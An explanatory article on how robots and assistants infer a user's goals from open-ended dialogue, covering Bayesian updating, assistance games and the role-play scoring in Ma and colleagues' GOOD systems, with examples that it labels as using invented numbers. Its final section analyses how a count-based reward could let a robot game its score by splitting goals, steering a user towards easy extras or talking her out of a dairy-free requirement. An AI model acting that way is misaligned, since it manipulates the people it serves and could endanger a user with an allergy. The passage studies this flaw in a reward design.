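# Inferring a user's goals in plain language with simulated dialogue, and using them to guide robots and other embodied agents

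## How a robot can learn what a person wants

Goal inference means working out what a person wants from what they say and do. Assistant robots need it because people leave things out of their instructions. One recent approach uses a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. The robot uses the model to simulate what people with different goals would say, then compares the results with what its own user says. This produces a set of possible goals in ordinary sentences, each with a degree of confidence. The robot updates the set during the conversation and acts on it. The same methods work for other *embodied agents*, meaning software that acts in a physical space or a simulation of one.

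Suppose a woman asks her household robot to gather the ingredients for a cake but does not mention that she is allergic to gluten. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu et al., 2025) starts from a similar request. Eggs, milk, sugar and flour will do for a basic cake, but she needs gluten-free flour, and someone else would want strawberries. They could all make the request in the same words, so a better grasp of English would not help the robot. Its designers cannot supply the missing information either, because they cannot foresee every user's wishes. The robot needs some idea of what people who talk like this tend to want, and a way to find out which of them it is talking to.

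A *goal description* is a sentence or short list in ordinary language that states what a user wants, such as "ingredients for a gluten-free cake". Most earlier work on robot learning represented goals with numbers instead, using two approaches.

### Learning before use and learning on the spot

*Offline preference learning* trains a model on preference judgments collected before anyone uses the model. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two outputs of a model and pick the better one. An algorithm fits a reward function, which gives every output a number, to their choices. Further training then pushes the model towards outputs with high numbers. The procedure isn't limited to one subject, so it can cover cooking, programming and travel at once, but it needs a great many judgments. More data would not fix its weakness in the cake case, because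 a single reward function fitted to many people's choices can correctly reflect that most of them are happy with wheat flour and still be wrong for the woman in the kitchen.

*Online inference* works out one user's goals during the interaction, without changing the weights of a language model or any other large network. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, did this with a robot arm that carried a cup to a table while a person stood close enough to push it. The arm's reward was a weighted sum of a few features, such as the length of the path, the height above the table and the tilt of the cup. When someone pushed the arm down, the software raised the weight on staying near the table and planned the rest of the motion again. The whole movement lasted 15 seconds. In a study with ten participants, people spent less force and less time on this arm than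 on one that gave way to a push and then went back to its old path. They rated its understanding of their wishes at 5.10 on a seven-point scale, against 1.70 for the other arm. (The researchers chose the "right" motion themselves and showed it to the participants beforehand, so the study tested whether people could convey a preference, and not whether the arm could discover an unknown one.)

A few pushes can replace a large dataset here because the designers have already chosen the features, so the arm only has to learn their weights. Preference questions can also work with little data. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) recovered rewards for simulated robot tasks from only a few well-chosen comparisons.

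A robot can infer the wrong goal when a person cares about something that is not among its features. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) asked twelve people to guide a robot arm holding a cup of coffee while keeping it away from their bodies. The robot had a feature for distance from a laptop but none for distance from a person. Some of the paths happened to avoid the laptop too, and from one of these the robot concluded, with high confidence, that the person wanted to protect the laptop. As a safeguard, the robot also estimated how well any available hypothesis explained the person's behaviour. This worked when the demonstrations fitted none of the features, but it failed in the laptop case because a wrong hypothesis fitted well. Similarly, if a user put back a bag of flour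 because it contained wheat, a shopping robot that knew only about price and sugar content could infer that she wanted to save money.

Ma and colleagues want the breadth of offline learning with as little data as online learning needs, so they express goals as sentences. A sentence can mention gluten even if no designer ever thought of it.

### Bayes' rule for goals

Online methods often treat what the user says as evidence, and weigh it with Bayes' rule:

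$$P(g \mid u) = \frac{P(u \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(u \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

Here $g$ is a *candidate goal*, a goal description the robot is considering, and $u$ is what the user has just said. $P(g)$ is the probability the robot gave that goal before the user spoke. $P(u \mid g)$ is the *likelihood*, the probability that the user would say those words if $g$ were the true goal. The sum in the denominator runs over every candidate goal $g'$ and makes the new probabilities add up to one. $P(g \mid u)$ is the new probability of the goal, and it replaces $P(g)$ when the user speaks again. The robot's *belief* is the set of candidate goals with their current probabilities.

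In an example with invented numbers, the robot starts with two candidate goals, an ordinary cake at 80% and a gluten-free cake at 20%. If both kinds of user are equally likely to say "get me the ingredients for a cake", the request doesn't change these probabilities. But if people with an allergy mention it half the time, a bare request is half as likely to come from them, and the gluten-free cake falls from 20% to about 11%. Not mentioning an allergy is weak evidence, and in this case it is misleading. The user then adds "not the normal flour, please". If this remark has a probability of 5 in 100 under the gluten-free goal and 1 in 1,000 under the ordinary one, the gluten-free cake rises from 11% to about 86%. Both likelihoods are small, as they are for any particular sentence, but the update depends only on their ratio, which is 50 to 1.

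In open conversation, the robot lacks two of the things this calculation requires. One is the list of candidate goals to sum over. Designers used to write this list in advance, as a handful of locations or a range of feature weights, but nobody can list every wish a person might express about a cake. The other is a source for likelihoods such as the 5 in 100.

### The noisily rational user

The usual source for the likelihood has been a model of people as *noisily rational*, or Boltzmann-rational: they mostly choose what is best for them, and they make small mistakes more often than large ones. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it in a form that covers many kinds of human behaviour:

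$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

The person picks option $c$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$. The function $\psi$ translates an option into robot behaviour, $r$ gives the person's reward for that behaviour, and $\beta$ sets how reliable the person is. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. With two options and $\beta = 1$, the person picks the better one 73% of the time if the rewards differ by 1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3.

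The model has theoretical support. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists several ways to derive it, including one that assumes an agent must spend energy to find out which option is best, though the paper also recommends looking for alternatives to the model. It is still used in RLHF, where *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as the standard assumption, usually with one fixed $\beta$ for all judgments. The model suits RLHF because the options are the two outputs on the screen, and each has a reward. It also applies when someone switches a robot off, because the person could have left it running.

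Speech is harder because a sentence has no reward of its own, so $\psi$ has to turn it into behaviour. Jeon and colleagues map an instruction to all the robot motions that are consistent with it. Taken literally, "do not go into the water" permits a robot to stand still forever. The formula avoids this by accounting for what else the person could have said. If she had wanted the robot to stay put, she would have told it to. Human listeners reason in much the same way, and the approach is sound for a small grid world with a short list of possible instructions.

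For the woman in the kitchen, $\mathcal{C}$ would have to contain everything she might have said instead. The answer also depends on how somebody draws up that list. Adding ten more ways to ask for gluten-free flour makes each one less probable under the gluten-free goal, and therefore weaker evidence for it, although nothing about the user has changed. Much ordinary talk, such as "my sister had a bad time at the last party", doesn't correspond to any particular basket of groceries. Ma and colleagues object more generally that people can be biased or short-sighted and may not know what they would find rewarding.

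### Assistance games

A robot can use Bayes' rule to revise its belief about what a person wants, but the rule doesn't determine how the robot should act while several goals remain plausible. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) treat this problem as a game between a human and a robot. At the start, the state of the world and a parameter $\theta$, which describes what the human wants, are set at random. Only the human sees $\theta$, but both players know how probable each value was. At every step, both see the state of the world, act, see each other's actions, and receive the same reward, which depends on $\theta$. Such models, in which a human and a robot share a reward that only the human knows at the start, are now called *assistance games*.

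In an assistance game, the robot and the person share a reward. This differs from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and infers their goals. A robot that simply copied the reward it inferred from a person getting their morning coffee would try to get coffee for itself, whereas the shared reward leads it to help the person get coffee.

Uncertainty about the goal also gives the robot a reason to ask questions. Suppose, as before, that the robot gives the gluten-free cake a probability of 11%, and that the right flour is worth 10 points to the user and the wrong flour nothing. If the robot buys wheat flour at once, it can expect about 8.9 points. If being asked bothers the user enough to subtract half a point, and she answers truthfully, asking first brings 9.5, so the robot should ask. If the probability of the gluten-free cake were 1%, buying wheat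 flour at once would bring 9.9 points, and the robot should not ask. A robot that was certain of the goal would never gain from asking, because no answer could change what it did. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to assistants that converse in ordinary language. It adds that a question is less valuable when the user can easily correct a mistake afterwards.

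The person also has a reason to teach the robot. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each either a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. Making one of each gives up 0.02 at first but leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50, which is a gain of 4.1.

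This is a problem for any robot that assumes people act as though nobody were watching. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports similar behaviour in a simulated kitchen, where the robot must infer which recipe the human wants. A single ingredient narrows down the recipes but doesn't identify one, and the best human strategy sometimes includes waiting, because picking up an ingredient would be more likely to mislead the robot.

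Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the robot's best behaviour can depend only on the state of the world and its current belief, which makes the game much easier to solve than cooperative games in general. But the number of hidden states is still the number of world states times the number of possible goals, and someone has to specify those goals before the game begins. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) argue that these two problems have kept the framework from carrying over to assistants that converse freely, and they extend it to goals that change during the interaction.

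### A language model as the speaker

One way to fill both gaps is to use a language model, which can generate candidate goals as text and also supply the likelihood.

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. As Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, set out, it is at bottom a conditional probability distribution $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_n)$: given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it and repeats. The program can also take a sentence that somebody has already spoken and read off how probable the model finds it. The probability of the sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what precedes it. Programs usually add up logarithms instead:

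$$\log P(u \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid \text{prompt}, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

This sum is the *log-probability* of the sentence.

A language model continues the text it is given, called the prompt, and the prompt can describe a speaker. If it describes a person who wants the ingredients for a gluten-free cake and is about to answer a robot's question about which flour to buy, the most plausible continuation is something such a person would say. Shanahan and colleagues describe this as role-play. The model can do this because its training text includes many novels, screenplays and interviews in which people with stated aims talk. To get a likelihood for Bayes' rule, the robot puts each candidate goal into the same prompt in turn and computes the probability of the user's actual words given that goal. Nobody has to assign rewards to sentences or list the other possible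 replies, because the model has learned from human writing how to assign a probability to every possible string of tokens.

The likelihood ought to average over everyone who has the goal in question, whether talkative or terse. Role-play with a language model comes closer to this than the term suggests, because a prompt that states only a goal leaves the rest of the character open. Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to a player of twenty questions who never settles on an object and only keeps the answers consistent with one another. If asked twice at the end of the game what the object was, such a player may name two different things. Leaving the character open does no harm when the model scores one sentence, but it is more of a problem when the model has to play one person through a long conversation. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026) reports that simple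 role prompts still do not guarantee a stable personality or consistent behaviour.

The scores can also mislead. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues warn that log-probabilities often react to typing errors and to the length of a text, neither of which is evidence of the user's goal. Length matters less when the robot scores the same words under every goal than when a program compares goal descriptions with one another, because a longer description tends to get a lower score simply for having more tokens.

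### Three uses of a simulated user

The literature often uses the term "user simulation" for quite different uses of a language model that plays a user. *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (Balog and Zhai, 2025) discusses simulated users for testing systems, for producing training data, and as a component of the assistant itself. The later sections label each system by these uses, because the same fault in a simulated user causes different problems in each.

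A simulated user inside the assistant is an *internal user model*. To infer the real user's goal or plan ahead, the assistant prompts this model to act as a person with each candidate goal in turn. The model has no access to the real user's goal. If it doesn't talk like real people, the assistant draws wrong conclusions about the user.

In experiments, a language model called an *external user simulator* often takes the place of the human participant. It works from a *user profile* (some papers call it a persona), a written description of preferences that the assistant never sees. A poor external simulator distorts the measurement of the assistant without changing the assistant itself. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that external simulators cooperate more readily than people do, which inflates the assistants' measured success rates.

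Developers also let an assistant practise on simulated users before real people use it. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) surveys this work. One system, UserRL, provides practice environments for tasks such as travel planning and clarifying what a user means. Another system rewrites precise requests as vague ones, so that the assistant learns to ask questions only when necessary. Training can build anything unrealistic about these simulated users into the assistant's weights.

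A single study may combine several of these uses. Ma and colleagues use one prompt to simulate a shopper with a given profile and another to score the shopper's words for each candidate goal. If the same model does both, the assistant may predict its test user better than it would predict real people. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues guard against this by giving their assistant an internal user model that differs from the simulator it talks to.

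## Scoring a user's words by role-play: the first system, 2024

Ma and colleagues published the first version of their system in October 2024, and Ma expanded the paper into a master's thesis at MIT, dated February 2025. The system keeps a list of candidate goals, which it scores by role-play and revises during the conversation. The thesis calls the method GOOD, short for "Goals for Open-ended Dialogue". A later system from the same group is also called GOOD, but it compares goals in pairs instead of adding up token probabilities.

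### One round of conversation

At the start, the list has a single entry, "Unspecified", which stands for a user who could want anything.

At the start of each round, a language model writes one open-ended question about the user's preferences. Its prompt describes the robot and its task, the conversation so far and the current state of the work, such as the contents of a shopping cart. The prompt leaves out the list of candidate goals, so the robot doesn't try to find the question that would best tell them apart. The user replies in any words they like. In the experiments, an external simulator played the user, but a person could type the replies instead.

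Next, the system scores the reply against every goal on the list. If "Unspecified" gets the highest score, a language model proposes new goals that fit the conversation. This always happens in the first round, when "Unspecified" is the only goal on the list. Because language models are slow and expensive, Ma and colleagues ask for new goals only when the existing ones explain the reply badly.

The system removes goals in every round. A language model reads the list of goals and the conversation, and picks out goals that the robot should not pursue because they are irrelevant, unlikely or unsafe. The system also drops any goal that has scored lowest for more than a set number of rounds. It then scores the same reply again against the revised list, so that the robot can act immediately on a goal the system has just added.

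In the action step, a language model receives the *k* highest-scoring goals and chooses from the available actions, such as putting an item in the cart. The system then checks whether the task is complete. A shopping conversation ends when the agent buys the basket, and a household one ends when the agent chooses the "task completed" action. Otherwise the agent asks another question, up to a limit of 20 rounds.

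### How role-play gives a score

To score a reply, the system fills in a template once for each candidate goal. The template describes someone answering a robot's questions to help it find the true goal, and it gives the candidate as that goal. The earlier conversation follows, then the robot's latest question and the user's actual reply. The system then adds up the log-probabilities the model assigns to the reply's tokens; the model generates no text at this stage.

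(Ma and colleagues describe this as a sum of "logits", which are the raw numbers a language model produces before it turns them into probabilities. Adding up raw logits would give the wrong answer, because the conversion subtracts an amount that differs from one goal's prompt to the next. They also call the total a log likelihood, which is what the converted numbers give.)

Instead of scoring the user's words under each possible goal, the system could ask the language model directly which goal the user has. *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2021) compares the same two options for sorting texts into categories. A *direct* model estimates $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label $y$ given a text $x$. A *channel* model picks the label with the highest $P(x \mid y)P(y)$, so it has to account for all the words in the text. The paper cites earlier studies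 in which channel models performed better when the test data differed from the training data. For a robot, the text is the user's reply and the label is the goal. The channel form also separates how common a goal is from how well it fits the user's words, which a direct answer combines.

An example with invented numbers shows the calculation. Suppose the list contains "I want cocoa", "I want noodles" and the unspecified goal, and the user says "I'd like something sweet". The log-probabilities of these words are −9 for cocoa, −13 for noodles and −11 with no stated goal. The system turns them back into probabilities and divides each by the total. For cocoa this gives

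$$\frac{e^{-9}}{e^{-9}+e^{-13}+e^{-11}} \approx 0.87$$

Noodles get about 0.02 and the unspecified goal about 0.12. The gap of 4 between cocoa and noodles means the words are about 55 times as probable from someone who wants cocoa.

This method relies on a speaker's description shifting the model's probabilities in the right direction. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) provides some evidence that it does. The researchers had a model write text in each of three roles, then measured how surprising each token was to a model when the prompt described the matching role and when it described only a helpful assistant. Surprise was low from the first tokens with the matching role, but with the generic prompt it started higher and fell as the text went on. The paper interprets this fall as an implicit Bayesian update towards the right role. However, a model wrote all the text, and people's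 replies may not match a model's predictions for their role so closely.

### When none of the goals fits

Suppose the user asks for "something refreshing" instead. A user who wanted cocoa or noodles would not naturally say this. The table compares the two replies, again with invented log-probabilities.

| Candidate goal | "Something sweet": log-probability | Belief | "Something refreshing": log-probability | Belief |
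|---|---|---|---|---|
| I want cocoa | −9 | 0.87 | −14 | 0.11 |
| I want noodles | −13 | 0.02 | −15 | 0.04 |
| Unspecified | −11 | 0.12 | −12 | 0.84 |

The unspecified goal has the highest probability, 0.84, so a language model proposes new goals, perhaps lemonade or iced tea. Without the unspecified goal, the other two would have shared all the probability. Cocoa would have had 0.73, and the robot would have started heating milk.

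A fixed threshold, such as rejecting every goal with a log-probability below −13, would not work as well. Long sentences and unusual words get a low log-probability under every goal, including the right one. The score for the unspecified goal also falls, so the system can compare the other scores with it.

Bayes' rule shows what the comparison measures. Dividing both sides of it by $P(g)$ gives

$$\frac{P(g \mid u)}{P(g)} = \frac{P(u \mid g)}{P(u)}$$

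Here $P(u)$ is the probability of the reply averaged over everything a user might want. If the prompt without a goal approximates this average, then a goal scores higher than "Unspecified" exactly when the reply makes that goal more probable. "Unspecified" scores highest when the reply makes every goal on the list less probable. The approximation may be rough, because a language model playing a person with no stated goal doesn't average over all possible goals.

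A wrong goal can pass this test if it fits the user's words better than average. Suppose the woman with the gluten allergy answers the robot's first question with "flour, eggs and sugar, please", and the list already contains an ordinary cake. Her words are probable under that goal, so "Unspecified" scores lower and gluten-free flour is never proposed. The robot arm that mistook a wish to protect a person for a wish to protect a laptop failed in the same way, since its wrong hypothesis also fitted the evidence. Replies such as "yes, that's fine" cause a milder problem. They are about equally probable under any goal, so a tiny difference can put "Unspecified" first and make the system ask for goals it doesn't need.

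### What the formula computes

In simpler notation, Ma and colleagues define the likelihood as

$$P(u \mid g) = \frac{s_g(u)}{\sum_{g' \in G} s_{g'}(u)}$$

where $s_g(u)$ is the language model's score for the reply $u$ when it plays a person with goal $g$, and $G$ is the current list of goals. This is the calculation in the cocoa example, but the result isn't a likelihood. For a fixed goal, the likelihoods of all the things a user could say must add up to one. In this formula the reply is fixed, and the values for the different *goals* add up to one. It is therefore already a posterior, the belief that Bayes' rule gives when every goal had the same probability beforehand. The 0.87 for cocoa is the robot's new belief in cocoa, on the assumption that cocoa, noodles and "anything" started out level.

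The wrong label doesn't cause an error by itself. If the robot combined these values with unequal starting probabilities using Bayes' rule, the shared denominator would cancel and the answer would be correct. But the belief update in the published pseudocode has no input for the previous belief. Its inputs are the language model, the goal list, the question, the reply and the transcript.

As a result, the robot's probabilities can stop reflecting what the user said earlier. Suppose the user has asked for something sweet, and answers the next question with "a large one, please". Because this reply is equally likely under all three entries, with a log-probability of −8, Bayes' rule would leave cocoa at 0.87, but the pseudocode gives each entry one third.

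The template still includes the earlier remark as part of the transcript, but this only partly makes up for the loss, because the system scores only the latest reply. The transcript can also weaken the effect of the stated goal. Once the model has read that the user wants something sweet, it can predict much of the next reply from that, whichever goal the template states. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* gives similar evidence, since surprise fell as a model with the wrong role in its prompt read more text and caught up. The system's memory is therefore mostly in the transcript and the goal list, which no longer includes rejected goals.

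Equal starting probabilities also don't reflect how common each goal is. Most people bake with wheat flour, so a robot should need some evidence before it rates an unusual diet as more likely. In this system, such knowledge can enter only through the goals that the language model proposes.

In the pseudocode, the robot's actions depend on the order of the goals' probabilities but not on their size. The system checks whether "Unspecified" has the highest score, and it passes the top *k* goals to the action step without their probabilities. A robot that gave cocoa 87% would act the same as one that gave it 35%, if both ranked the goals in the same order. Ma and colleagues argue in the thesis that an agent should track its uncertainty so that it acts only on goals it is extremely certain about. That would require a threshold, or a comparison between asking and acting like the one in an assistance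 game. Here the robot asks one question per round whether or not it needs to.

Another problem is that Bayes' rule assumes exactly one of the candidate goals is true. The prompt that generates them asks for possible actions the robot could take, and a user may want several at once. Someone baking a gluten-free strawberry cake wants the robot to fetch both the strawberries and the special flour. If they talk about flour, the system lowers the probability of fetching strawberries, even though they want strawberries as much as before. Acting on several top goals at once reduces this problem, provided that the list doesn't fill up with different wordings of the same goal.

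The length of a reply usually doesn't change the order of the goals, since the system scores the same words under each of them. But it does affect how strongly the system favours one goal, because small differences in probability accumulate over the reply. Suppose each token is, on average, 1.22 times as probable from a cocoa drinker as from a noodle eater. The odds in favour of cocoa are then 2.7 to 1 after 5 tokens and about 21,000 to 1 after 50. This certainty is justified if the model's probabilities are accurate. But if the model wrongly treats cocoa drinkers as chattier, a talkative user will produce the same certainty without real evidence. Dividing each goal's total by the number of tokens would make the belief less extreme without changing the order, but the result would no longer follow from Bayes' rule.

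### Models that hide their probabilities

To score a reply, the system needs the probability that the model assigns to words it did not write. Anyone who runs a model on their own computers can get these probabilities, but a company that sells access to a model may return only text. Reasoning models also complicate scoring because they write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the probability of the answer depends on those steps.

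*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which uses role-play scoring in the game of 20 Questions, gets around this problem by asking reasoning models to state the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as decimal numbers. The researchers prompt a model to play the answerer, with a particular object in mind, and then ask it a yes-or-no question. With ordinary models, they read the two probabilities from the tokens. They also discard a candidate object if any answer so far had a probability of 0.2 or less given that object.

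Scoring a user's words this way is easier in 20 Questions than in a kitchen. With only two possible answers, a model can reasonably state a probability for each, and a cut-off of 0.2 works. In free conversation, it would have to estimate the probability of one exact sentence out of everything a person might say. The correct probability could easily be below 1 in 10,000, so every goal would fail the cut-off.

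*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the same idea to single words. In the party game Chameleon, players give one-word clues about a secret word, and one of them is secretly an impostor. The researchers prompt a model as though each player in turn were the impostor, and compare the probabilities it gives to the clue that somebody actually spoke. The logarithm of the ratio between two of these probabilities says how strongly the clue favours one suspect over another. (Whether a language model's own beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires is a separate question.)

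### Testing the scoring step on its own

Ma and colleagues tested the role-play scores separately from the rest of the system. The scoring step had to pick the right option from 20 rephrased ones, where a random guess would be correct 5% of the time. They used two sizes of Llama 3, a Meta model with public weights.

| Model | Correct | Correct with "Unspecified" added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.4% | 93.2% |
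| Llama 3 70B | 88.3% | 86.4% |

The scores are high, so a model that plays a person with a stated goal can usually identify a paraphrase of that goal. Adding the unspecified goal lowered the scores only slightly. It presumably outscored the right answer in about one case in 80 with the smaller model and one in 50 with the larger. In a conversation, each of these errors would trigger an unnecessary search for new goals.

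Ma and colleagues point out that the larger model did worse. These were "Instruct" models, which Meta had trained further to follow requests. A model that gets better at answering like an assistant doesn't necessarily get better at predicting what a shopper would say, but we can't tell from this test whether that explains the gap.

Matching reworded options is also easier than following a conversation, because a reworded goal keeps its meaning. In a real conversation, a person may reply vaguely, mention several goals or leave out the one that matters, and the right goal may not be on the list.

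### A shop and a simulated house

The complete system worked in a text-based grocery shop, where the agent filled a cart, and in AI2-THOR, a simulator of indoor rooms made at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

*AI2-THOR* (Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2017) describes 120 simulated kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms that artists designed by hand from photographs. An agent acts through separate commands, such as moving ahead or picking something up, and can change the state of objects, for example by opening a microwave or slicing a loaf of bread. A command fails if its conditions don't hold, so the agent can't open a microwave on the other side of the room. After each command, the simulator returns a picture of the scene and a written record of the objects. According to the simulator's documentation, Ai2's *environment state*, this record includes each object's type, position,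 temperature, materials and any container it is in.

In the experiments, the language models worked from text alone, so they did not have to recognise a mug in a picture. Between actions, the robot teleported to a place where it could interact with the next object instead of walking there. Ai2 explains that the teleport command can put the agent anywhere in the scene in a single step. If the mug was in a closed cupboard, the pick-up action opened the cupboard automatically. The software also identified for the robot which stove knob controlled which burner.

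If an action failed partway through the sequence the language model had chosen, the robot had to undo the steps before it. The failed action itself needed no undoing, because an unsuccessful action in AI2-THOR leaves the scene unchanged. Ma and colleagues undid the steps by resetting the whole room and replaying every action from a list of earlier successes. For example, if the robot put a mug on the table in one round, then sliced the bread and failed to open the fridge in the next, the reset would restore the loaf and the replay would put the mug back on the table.

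A real robot can't do this with bread, and it would also have to physically grasp objects. Ai2 says in *MolmoSpaces, an open ecosystem for embodied AI* (2026) that its earlier simulators used simplified physics and "magic grasps", in which an object counts as held once it enters a sphere around the gripper. The household tests therefore measured whether the system chose suitable objects and actions for a user, not whether a machine could carry them out.

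### How the full system did

Ma and colleagues compared the system with two reduced versions. The "No Goals" version kept no list of goals and chose its actions from the user's latest reply and the earlier conversation. The "No Inference" version kept the list but replaced the channel approach with a direct one, asking a language model which goal was most likely and which was least likely and should be removed.

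The evaluation used ten user profiles for the shop and five for the house, with one run of each version of the system per profile. A language-model judge, given the user's profile, scored each run 20 times for how reasonable the cart or the robot's actions were. The researchers also collected 13 human ratings for the shop and 19 for the house.

The full system beat the "No Inference" version. Once the robot has a list of goals, then, it does better to score the user's words by role-play than to ask a model to name the likeliest goal. (The description of "No Inference" mentions only one goal going to the action step. If the full system passed on more than one, that could account for some of its advantage.)

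The results against the "No Goals" version were weaker. Human ratings showed no significant gain from the full system in either setting, and the judge's ratings showed one in the shop but not in the house. So, as far as people could tell, an agent that read the whole conversation did about as well as one that turned the conversation into goals and calculated a probability for each.

This is less surprising given that the conversations lasted at most twenty rounds. That fits easily within what a language model can read at once, so the "No Goals" agent could read every remark. In the pseudocode, the full system's action step receives only a few short goals. If the user mentioned in round two that their son hates raisins and no goal on the list includes this, the robot may buy raisins. Role-play scoring helps choose the best goals on the list, but it can't recover details that are missing from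 all of them.

The tests were also too small to rule out a modest benefit. With five household profiles, even a system that did better on all five would not reach the usual 5% significance level on a two-sided sign test, which counts only wins and losses. Two equally good systems have a 1 in 16 chance, or about 6%, of producing five wins or five losses. Scoring each run 20 times doesn't help, because it only shows how much the judge's scores vary for the same cart. Measuring how much the system's performance varies would require more conversations and more profiles.

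The judge also had faults. It was instructed to assess whether the items in the cart were reasonable for the task and the user. Because an empty cart contains no unreasonable items, the researchers had to set the scores for empty carts to zero by hand. The judge was also instructed not to penalise inefficiency, so an agent that asked fifteen questions could score as well as one that asked three.

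In the 2024 version of the paper, a judge also rated 97.2% of the proposed goals reasonable in the shop and 95.8% in the house. For goals removed from the lists, the figures were 99.1% and 93.2%. The judge saw the task and the conversation but not the user's profile, so buying ordinary flour would seem reasonable for anyone who had asked for cake ingredients, including someone with an allergy they hadn't mentioned.

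In the abstract of the 2024 version, Ma and colleagues wrote that their method outperformed two reduced versions of it, one without explicit goals and one without probabilistic inference. They then had judge scores from five trials and listed studies with people as future work. The human ratings in the thesis support only the claim about inference. In the thesis abstract, they say only that they compare the method with the two reduced versions.

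## Comparing candidate goals in pairs: the GOOD system of 2025 and 2026

The same group replaced its first system within a year. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* introduced the new one in August 2025, and the researchers retitled the paper *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* in a 2026 revision. In a note on the 2024 paper, Ma and colleagues now direct readers to this successor, which they say has a "different agent pipeline and methodological approach". The new system is also called GOOD and still keeps a list of written goals, but a language model now compares them two at a time, and the robot acts on a goal that has won often enough.

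### Goals that change during the conversation

In an ordinary assistance game, the human has a single hidden preference that comes from a known range and never changes. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AssistanceZero* that researchers had explored such games only in simple settings. A shopper is harder to model this way because she may decide some of what she wants only while talking to the robot.

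An *open-universe assistance game* replaces the fixed preference with a set of goals, $G_t$, that can change at every step $t$. Each goal is a piece of ordinary language, and the universe is "open" because nobody decides beforehand which goals can occur. The human and the robot share a reward that counts how many of the active goals are satisfied. In simplified notation:

$$R(s_t, G_t) = \sum_{g \in G_t} \mathbf{1}[\,g \text{ is true in } s_t\,]$$

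Here $s_t$ is the state of the world, such as the contents of a basket, and the bracket equals 1 if the goal is true in that state and 0 if it is false.

Suppose a user tells the robot to buy ingredients for a cake, which is one active goal. The robot puts flour, sugar, eggs and butter in the basket, and the reward is 1. The user then adds that the cake should be vanilla, serve 12 people and contain no dairy, so there are now four active goals. If the basket holds enough for 12, it satisfies two of them. It fails the other two because it contains no vanilla and butter is a dairy product. When the robot adds vanilla and swaps the butter for dairy-free margarine, the reward rises to 4.

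The researchers base this design on cognitive science research that describes people as constructing their preferences while they choose. *Beyond expert users* (2026) starts from a similar idea and argues that agents should help people form their preferences as well as ask about them. Its transcripts show OpenAI's GPT-5.2 doing this badly. In one, the model asked a single round of questions, the user said they were "open" or "flexible" about most of the rest, and the model proposed to move on with several features undecided. In another, 14 of the model's 20 questions asked again about requirements the user had already stated.

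A changing set of goals makes it harder to prove anything about the robot's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot needs to track only the state of the world and its current belief, but they assumed a fixed preference and known starting probabilities. Ma's group does not claim that GOOD plays the open-universe game optimally, or that its belief converges on what the user wants. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows preferences to change between rounds, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so the assistant can't influence it. In an open-universe game, the robot's questions may affect which goals the user forms.

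### What the reward encourages

In the cake example, the reward rose from 1 to 2 when the user mentioned more wishes, even though the basket had not changed and had just turned out to be wrong.

The count also gives every goal the same weight. A vanilla cake for 12 made with butter satisfies three of the four goals, and so does a dairy-free chocolate cake for 12. For a user with a milk allergy, the wrong flavor is a small disappointment, but the butter is dangerous. Rewording the goals can also change which cake scores higher. Splitting "no dairy" into "no milk", "no butter" and "no cream" makes it worth up to three points instead of one, even though the user wants the same thing. A robot able to influence the wording could raise its score by splitting goals it had already satisfied.

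It could also gain by steering the user towards easy goals. Suppose the shop has no dairy-free margarine, so the robot can satisfy only three of her four goals. It asks whether she would like candles, napkins and paper plates as well. If she says "sure", it can satisfy six goals out of seven. Using the fraction of goals satisfied instead of the number doesn't solve the problem, because the fraction also rises, from 75% to 86%. The robot could do even better by asking whether the cake really has to be dairy-free. If she drops that requirement, it can satisfy all her remaining goals.

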